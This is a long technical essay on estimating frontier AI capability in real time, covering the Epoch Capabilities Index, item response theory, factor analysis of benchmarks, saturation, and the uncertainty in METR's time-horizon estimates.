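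This problem affects statements about speed most, because a rate of progress needs a unit. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, avoids part of the problem because it has its own unit. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Equal drops in loss also need not mean equal gains in capability.

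Statements about the level of a latent index can be checked against observable results, because each index value implies a set of predicted scores. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert one into the other, with 90% ranges. A nowcaster could then announce the index value together with the score it implies on each of several tests. Rescaling the index would not change these predictions, because the curves would stretch by the same amount. It is probably sensible to estimate an index and judge the nowcast by named scores, including some from benchmarks that the nowcaster left out of the index.

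Even with this reply, a claim such as "progress has doubled in speed" depends on the unit. Anyone making such a claim should specify the unit, for example points on a particular test or minutes of time horizon, and accept that another unit may give another answer. The predicted scores are also not always close to the actual ones. o3 and GPT-5 mini have almost equal index values, and so almost the same expected score on FrontierMath, but o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%.

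### Two economic targets that nobody observes

Economists have long estimated quantities that no agency can measure. One is the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend or potential level. Central banks use it to judge whether an economy is overheating or has room to grow.

*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) tested how well economists could have known the output gap at the time. It applied eight standard methods to the US data available in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, then compared the results with estimates made from the data available in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With five of the methods, the first and later estimates disagreed more than 40% of the time about whether the economy was above or below its potential. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates from the 1980s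 and early 1990s had similarly large revisions.

To find the cause, Orphanides and van Norden reran the methods on the corrected data, cutting the series off at each quarter. Using corrected data removed only a minor part of the problem. Most of it came from estimating the trend, which is hardest at the end of a series because it takes data from later quarters to tell whether a slowdown was a slump or the start of slower growth. For example, the simplest method first put output at the low point of the 1975 recession far below trend, but with hindsight put it roughly on trend. Adding inflation data did not make the estimates more reliable, because estimating the extra coefficients added errors.

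Estimates can also undergo large revisions even after many years, as Quast and Wolters (2023) found in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*. A test of early estimates therefore depends on which later estimate the researcher treats as final. Once Quast and Wolters allowed for revisions that followed the global financial crisis, the improvement in early estimates since the mid-1990s looked much smaller than previous work had suggested.

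Estimating whether the latest models are ahead of trend is the AI counterpart of estimating the output gap. This is harder than estimating how good the models are, because it requires both their current level and a trend that will change as later models are released. A nowcast of the level might work reasonably well even if a claim of acceleration based on the same data turned out to be wrong.

The Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index of business conditions is a more encouraging precedent. *Real-Time Measurement of Business Conditions* (Aruoba, Diebold and Scotti, 2008) treats business conditions as latent because the business cycle consists of the joint movement of many variables. The Philadelphia Fed's *Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* now combines six series, from weekly claims for unemployment benefit to quarterly GDP. Its average is zero and it has no natural unit. The bank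 uses past recessions to explain a value of −3.0, which would indicate noticeably worse conditions than at any time in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, when the index never fell below −2.0.

Aruoba and colleagues concede that "we can never see the true factor, even ex post", so one of their tests used simulated data. They generated forty years of data from a known factor, hid the values that a statistician would not observe, and tried to recover the factor. Their estimate from GDP and employment alone had a correlation of 0.72 with the true factor, and adding weekly jobless claims raised this to 0.98. The result supports the use of frequent data, but the simulated economy obeyed the model's own equations. The test therefore does not show how well the method works when the data don't follow those equations, which is what builders of an AI index would most need to know.

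Another test used the recession dates that a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets long afterwards. The original ADS estimates matched these dates well, except for one broad disagreement in the mid-1960s. Diebold (2020), in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, also compared the values that the Philadelphia Fed published during the pandemic with its later estimates for the same days. At the end of May 2020 the index was still very low. After a strong employment report on 5 June, the revised index put the return to growth in early or mid-May. Users therefore learned of the return to growth a few weeks late, but more than a year before the NBER announced the end of the recession in July 2021.

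Diebold could make this comparison because the bank keeps every version of the index as first published. An AI nowcaster could easily do the same, but agreement between early and late estimates is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, since an index that was always zero would never need revising. The ADS index can also be checked against recession dates. For AI, the closest equivalent would be scores on tests that weren't used in the estimate.

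### Why the highest estimate overstates the frontier

The obvious way to estimate the frontier is to take the highest value on the list. On average this gives too high a figure, even if the estimate for each model is right on average. Write the estimate for model i as its true capability plus noise:

xᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ

The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the model that is actually best, and sometimes it is higher because another model scored well by chance. On average, it must therefore lie above the true frontier.

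The bias is larger when the leading models' true values are closer together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and several models have the same true value, the highest estimate exceeds that value by an average of 0.56σ with two models, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. For example, if σ is 2 index points and five models all have a true value of 150, the highest estimate will average 152.3. With the same σ, the bias practically disappears if one model's true value is 10 points above that of its only rival.

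Having more leading models can therefore look like progress. In this example, the highest estimate rises by about 1.2 points when the number of equally good leading models goes from two to five, even though no model has improved. A chart of records is more misleading still, because a lucky result stays at the top until another model beats it, and progress can then seem to stall.

Testing each model at several settings and keeping the best result adds another maximum. In the table, GPT-5's index is 0.37 points higher at medium reasoning than at high, although the high setting did better on both benchmarks shown. The difference may be noise, but a list of maximums would keep the medium value. Companies that publish only their best scores add further selection, which Epoch AI tries to limit by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

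One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of comparable models, by an amount that depends on the noise. If true capabilities within the group vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average, which matches the Kalman gain of 0.5 in the earlier worked example. A leader at 154 in a group averaging 150 would come down to 152. Alternatively, the nowcaster could average the top three models, which cuts the bias from 1.16σ to 0.55σ in the example with five equal models. When the models differ, however, that average no longer estimates the capability of the best one.

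The most direct remedy is to retest the top-scoring model on fresh tasks and use only the second score. That score is right on average for that model, but it may fall slightly short of the frontier because the model that scored highest on the first test was not necessarily the best.

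## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A GDP nowcast can fill in missing figures because its indicators share a common cause, the state of the economy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that AI benchmark scores also share a single cause, a general level of capability, and uses it to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The evidence supports this assumption fairly well for models released years apart, but less well for leading models released around the same time, which are the ones a nowcast is about.

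### From school exams to benchmarks

The ECI adapts item response theory (IRT). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, IRT began in educational testing as a way to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. In the simplest form of IRT, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty.

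Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, but we can use the scores of students who took both exams to estimate how much harder one exam is than the other. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each exam as a single question. Suppose the students who took both average 80% on exam A and 50% on exam B. On the standard curve, B is then harder than A by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units. A student who took only A and scored 70% is 0.85 units above the difficulty of A. Another who took only B and scored 40% is 0.41 units below the difficulty of B. That is 0.98 units above the difficulty of A, so the second student has the higher estimated ability despite the lower score.

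In the ECI, AI models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

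| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For example, the calculation for WeirdML at 150 is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.368)) = 0.59. The last row follows from the same curve, where going from 20% to 80% always takes 2 × ln 4 (about 2.77) divided by the slope.

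Near the midpoint, an extra point of capability adds about 2 percentage points to the WeirdML score and 5 to the ARC-AGI score. If a model scores ten percentage points too high by luck, its estimated capability rises by about 5 points if WeirdML is the only evidence and by about 2 if ARC-AGI is. ARC-AGI therefore gives a more precise estimate, but over a narrower range of capability. A model with a capability of 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, so a better model could score only slightly higher on ARC-AGI.

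### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relied on developers' own reports for 14 mostly older ones. It rescales the scores so that random guessing scores zero. When a model has results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI keeps the best one for each benchmark, which biases the scores somewhat upward.

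The current version of the index uses Bayesian methods to estimate all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, then uses the scores to determine which combinations of values are plausible. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

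To do this, the method needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which suits scores because it covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ is a benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, then:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

If σ is 10 percentage points, a model expected to score 50% would typically score within 10 points of that, and a model expected to score 90% would typically score within 6. The method estimates a separate σ for each benchmark from the data, so erratic benchmarks have less influence than consistent ones. The Kalman gain similarly gives noisier data less weight in a GDP nowcast.

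A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 1. The rule excludes models with little informative data, but it also delays a new model's estimate until enough suitable results exist.

Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Some such rule is necessary because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected benchmark scores unchanged. Fixing these two values leaves the anchor models with no uncertainty, although their benchmark scores are as noisy as any others. The noise moves into the intervals of the other models, and its effect grows with distance from the anchors. If noise made the gap between the anchors look 10% too small, a model that belonged at 170 would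 come out at 130 + 40/0.9 = 174.4. This affects the frontier most, because every model better than GPT-5 lies beyond the upper anchor.

The earlier version of the index used least squares, choosing the values that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on large values. A ten-point error counted the same on an erratic benchmark as on a consistent one, and the same near 95% as near 50%. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI still estimates its separate indices for mathematics and software this way, with benchmark difficulties and slopes taken from the Bayesian fit. It gets intervals for them by resampling each model's scores with replacement and refitting capability, about 10,000 times.

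### How well one number predicts scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, tested the method in December 2025. Three researchers from Epoch AI and two from Google DeepMind, which funded the work, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with three scores or fewer and fitted the rest by least squares.

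A fit using one capability number per model, and a difficulty and a slope per benchmark, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Fitted scores were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Within individual benchmarks, the fit accounted for an average of 71% of the variation for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

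The researchers also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted about equally well. The scores therefore do not determine the shape of the curve, and the even spacing of the ECI depends on that shape.

A more demanding test used METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both. When they tested the line on the remaining models, it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. This is good evidence that pooling benchmarks gives information about tasks outside the pool. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so they would have to be removed before repeating the test on the current version.

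Standard IRT uses answers to individual questions, but these are not available for many AI benchmarks, so the method uses whole benchmarks instead. One weakness of this approach is that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the index would count it twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. The current list includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as well as OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and these pairs probably overlap to some extent.

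Overlap also makes the credible intervals too narrow. On a benchmark like WeirdML, with noise of 10 percentage points, a single score near 50% estimates capability with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. Scores from four such benchmarks reduce this to 2.5 if their errors are unrelated, as the method assumes, but only to about 4.0 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

### The missing equation for time

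The ECI resembles the first equation of a dynamic factor model, with capability as the factor and the slopes as loadings. It also handles uneven benchmark coverage in much the same way, because an AI model's existing scores imply values for the missing ones.

The ECI lacks the second equation, which describes how the factor moves from one period to the next. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power. If a company's last three models scored 145, 150 and 155, the method starts its estimate of the fourth from the same flat range it uses for any other model. When a model is released, a dynamic factor model would give a rough estimate with a wide band before anyone had published test results. The ECI gives no estimate for any model, released or unreleased, until someone publishes its scores.

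The omission has an advantage. Because the index doesn't assume steady progress, researchers can use it to study whether progress is steady. An index that filled gaps from a trend would partly return that trend to anyone who looked for one. A nowcaster could keep the two apart by leaving the ECI as it is and adding an equation for the frontier on top:

frontier this month = frontier last month + usual monthly gain + shock

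The shock would have to allow for the sudden jumps that come with releases.

The ECI also leaves out compute and usage data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add resources to a statistical model of this type. It treats a language model's skills as the sum of two parts. One part is common to the model's family, such as all versions of Llama 3, and represents how well the developer turns resources into skill. The other depends on the model's size and the amount of text in its training data. An S-shaped curve with beta noise then relates skills to scores, much as in the ECI. Given a model's planned size and training data, the method can produce a prediction interval for its benchmark scores before anyone trains it.

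This would be very useful in a nowcast, but Cai and colleagues used open models, whose size and training data are public. Developers rarely publish either for frontier models. The outside estimates that exist are uncertain, and the method does not account for uncertainty in its inputs.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index takes a simpler approach, averaging scores on a set list of tests with fixed weights. Anyone can check the arithmetic. According to *One Capability or Many?*, Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs every model on the same tests with the same software. This consistency removes differences caused by the test set-up. In July 2026 its leaderboard covered 548 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

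Fixed weights also have drawbacks. A gain from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 45% to 50%, although on an ECI benchmark with a slope of 0.1 the first would imply 7.5 points of capability and the second 2.0. When the company replaces old tests with harder ones, it has to retest the old models to keep old and new values comparable. Such an index is probably most useful to a nowcaster as one well-measured indicator among several.

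### One factor or several

Benchmarks tend to rank AI models similarly, even across categories. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Factor analysis estimates how many separate influences are needed to explain such correlations. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu analysed 96 model configurations, each with scores on the same 12 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation. Zhu tested for others by comparing each component's strength with that of the corresponding component in random data of the same size. The first had a strength of 9.53, against 1.79 for random data. The second had 0.91, against 1.57, so by this test there was only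 one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It used Artificial Analysis data too, so the two results are not independent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a smaller general component, about half of the variation in scores, in a more varied collection of benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from the many missing scores, which Epoch AI filled in with averages from similar models.

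These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. Each score is then the sum of a shared time trend and a part unrelated to the other score. If the trend has a variance of 9 across the sample and each unrelated part has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released in the same month, the trend is the same, so the correlation is zero.

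Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts. In a three-factor analysis, this reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a substantial general factor seems to remain after allowing for time. The size of the drop is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from −5 to +33 percentage points. The adjustment may also remove too much, because some of what release date predicts is real improvement in capability.

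Comparing models within shorter periods gives a similar hint. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured the general component on four benchmarks in each period. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The first group had eight models and the second had four, so the drop is only a reason to check again with more data. Two of the four benchmarks were also close to their ceilings by the later period, which by itself lowers correlations.

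Among current models, the clearest second factor is specialisation by company. When Greg Burnham removed the general component from Epoch AI's data, he found a borderline significant contrast between benchmarks on which Anthropic's Claude models do well, mostly computer tasks that take many steps, and those on which they do badly, such as vision and advanced mathematics. He named it "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index. Epoch AI's indices for separate fields can show such differences between models, but they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because the method scales them all to rise at the same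 overall pace.

Zhu tested whether extra factors improve predictions by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. On four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods, but extra factors made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. A nowcaster who used a single factor would lose only a little accuracy, at least on benchmarks similar to those already in the set.

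*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of individual answers, supports a mix of general and benchmark-specific factors. It compared six possible factor structures on more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, measuring how well each structure separated right from wrong answers not used in fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Letting those separate factors correlate fitted the original data even better but scored only 0.77 on unseen answers, a typical sign of overfitting.

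In all six structures, results on some questions remained correlated after accounting for the factors. This violates the assumption of uncorrelated errors, which the ECI also makes. Many models on that leaderboard were modified copies of a few originals, so the 4,000 models provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

How many factors a researcher finds can also depend on technical choices. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 sets of reasoning tasks on the same leaderboard. A standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variation and largely tracked model size. Removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then proposed a model that includes size directly and transforms the scores to undo the S-shaped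 curve. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The size term probably didn't cause the split, because a version with the transformation but no size term gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%).

Estimating several skills at once also requires more data. A Bayesian variant of the ECI with four axes (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) had only about 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs produced different axes until its builders assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. The variant then predicted left-out scores better than a single axis did, although four of ten runs still placed the human test-takers differently. No frontier model had taken the older question-answering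 tests that defined the fourth axis, so the frontier's position on that axis came from the assumptions.

For now, a nowcaster would do best with one general factor, plus a term for each field or company where the prediction errors show a consistent pattern. GDP models work similarly. With these terms, a strong month for software benchmarks would raise the estimate for mathematics less than it would with the general factor alone.

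### Why scores rise together

A strong common factor in benchmark scores does not show what causes it. In Epoch AI's discussion of Claudiness, Burnham distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

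*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like the deep world. All language models begin by learning to predict internet text, and this shared training may be the main influence on their performance on most tests, whatever happens afterwards. Burnham leans slightly the other way, because Claude's weakness in mathematics suggests that skill at programming does not automatically carry over to other areas. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if it did.

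The difference matters for a nowcast when a benchmark is missing. In a deep world, good results in programming and mathematics are evidence about untested legal work. In a contingent world, they are evidence only while developers keep investing in legal work at the usual rate. If developers stopped, the estimate for legal work would keep rising with the other benchmarks, and no indicator in the model would show the error.

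A third possible cause is contamination, in which a model sees a benchmark's questions during training and can then answer them from memory. If contamination affects many benchmarks at once, their scores rise together without any gain in ability, and a factor model's estimate of ability will rise with them. Developers can produce a similar effect without leaked questions by training on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test.

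Epoch AI looked for this by estimating capability separately from two groups of benchmarks created since 2024: nine for which at least one major developer had reported a score, and ten for which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate given in the same paper. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. This rules out a very large effect, but not a moderate one. Reporting a score is also only a rough sign that a developer trained towards a test, and if a developer trained on tasks similar to both groups, the comparison would show no difference.

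Moderate contamination can distort a rate of progress while barely changing the ranking of models. *One Capability or Many?* gives the example of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Checking that the best model still came first would not have revealed this shift.

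Burnham suggests telling the explanations apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether it follows the general factor. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, though, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also tend to attract attention, which biases any collection of surprising tests. A nowcaster could reduce both problems by commissioning a few private benchmarks in fields chosen in advance and using them only to check the index.

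## Saturation and the loss of information at the frontier

Anyone who uses scores from a saturated benchmark in a nowcast has to know how much information those scores still contain. They can calculate this with the ECI's noise model.

### The information in one score

Statisticians can measure the information in an observation as one divided by the variance of the estimate it gives. In the ECI's model, a score with an expected value of p has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. The information follows in two steps:

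1. One extra point of capability raises the expected score by about slope × p(1 − p). This effect is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends.
2. Dividing the standard deviation of the score by this effect converts it into points of capability, which gives 2σ / (slope × √(p(1 − p))).

Squaring this and dividing one by the result gives:

information = slope² × p(1 − p) / (4σ²)

ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4. Suppose its noise is 8 percentage points (0.08). For a model with a capability of 145.4, the information is 0.0441 × 0.25 / 0.0256 = 0.43, so the capability estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 capability points. For a model at 168.8, the expected score is 99.3%, the information is 0.012 and the standard deviation is 9 capability points. About 35 such scores, with independent errors, would provide as much information as one score at the midpoint.

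The table compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, whose slope is only 0.08, assuming the same noise for both.

| Capability | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: information | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 155 | 88% | 0.18 | 68% | 0.054 |
| 168.8 | 99% | 0.012 | 87% | 0.029 |

ARC-AGI is seven times as informative at the midpoint, but less than half as informative at 168.8.

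The formula uses only the mean and spread of the scores. The full beta distribution gives more information near the ceiling, about 0.05 at 168.8, but only because it treats 99.9% and 99.99% as meaningfully different scores, a difference too small for a benchmark with a few hundred questions to measure.

A nowcasting model could account for saturation through the Kalman gain. If the prediction for a new model has a standard deviation of 2 points, an ARC-AGI score near the midpoint would get a weight of 63%, and one at 168.8 would get a weight of 5%. The standard GDP model could not do this, because its indicators always respond to the factor by the same amount. When scores levelled off at 99%, its estimate of capability would level off too.

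Economists rarely face saturation, since measures such as payrolls and factory output have no ceiling. Business survey indices do have one, usually 100, but they measure change since the previous month and so tend to return to the middle of their range. Benchmark scores measure a level, so as long as AI improves, they move towards the ceiling and stay there.

A benchmark's real ceiling can also be lower than 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A method that assumed a ceiling of 100% would count a perfect model's missing 7% as weakness, and would underestimate that model and every later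 one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, is also saturating. According to Lee, the best score rose from 13.4% at its release to 44.7% by April 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though with tools. By the formula, the test was most informative about the best models around last spring.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon postpones saturation by using tasks of very different lengths. Its suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest, such as repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot, take about 30 hours.

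METR measures how long a skilled person would take on each task by paying people to attempt it under timed conditions and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Often nobody has succeeded, or nobody has tried, and a researcher estimates the time instead. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the suite, 61% of human attempts succeeded and only 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

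An AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and either passes or fails. METR (2026) fits a curve that can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is 50%), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability.

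Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

### Why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

METR's time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With few tasks that were clearly too hard for the model, METR could not set a tight upper limit on its time horizon.

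Nineteen tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one. On the fitted curve, with β at 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on 46% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon on 56%. That 10-point difference is smaller than the standard error of a success rate measured on 19 unrelated tasks, which is about 11 percentage points.

Eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

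The choice of statistical model mattered too. Until March 2026, METR's method included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested other changes to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
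| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for random errors in human times | Roughly 30% lower for frontier models, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better. This happened because the standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there force the fit towards a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length.

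Most of these changes lower the estimate but leave it inside the published interval. METR considers the small and uneven set of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these changes. For example, almost all of the difference in the private-task result came from a few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

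The 80% horizon is still well below 30 hours, but reporting it is not an easy way to extend the suite's life because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Other reasonable shapes raised it by up to 100%. Higher thresholds need even more data. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

### Levels and doubling times

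Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the results, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

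If every recorded human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon doubles too. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. Suppose METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, so that the recorded time was the true time raised to the power 0.9. The measured doubling time would then be 11% too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

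ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. When a person gives up on a task after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours, but METR's average excludes failed attempts. Most of METR's own corrections lower horizons, so it is hard to say whether the published levels are too high or too low.

Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without assuming this, they estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR's assumption roughly held over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although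 both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their estimates by holding out whole task families and predicting the results on them. Both of their statistical models beat their baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's intervals therefore understate the uncertainty in the horizons of older models, which anchor the early part of the trend.

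Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's figures may therefore be better as an index of ability than as a measure of how long a task a model can complete. A nowcaster could use them as an index without believing that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do half of all 12-hour tasks.

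Saturation can also distort a trend by affecting which models are included in the fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows its data source in excluding models with an estimated 50% horizon above 16 hours from trend fits. The aim is sensible because estimates that high are unreliable, but the rule excludes models based on their estimated horizons rather than their true ones. If five models each have a true horizon of 16 hours, those with lucky scores are excluded, so the average estimate for the rest is too low. It would be better to keep the excluded models and record their horizons as "above 16 hours", which standard methods for censored data can handle.

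### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

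*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of frontier models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold each year, and going from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months. However, the 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so part of the increase may be due to the change in tasks.

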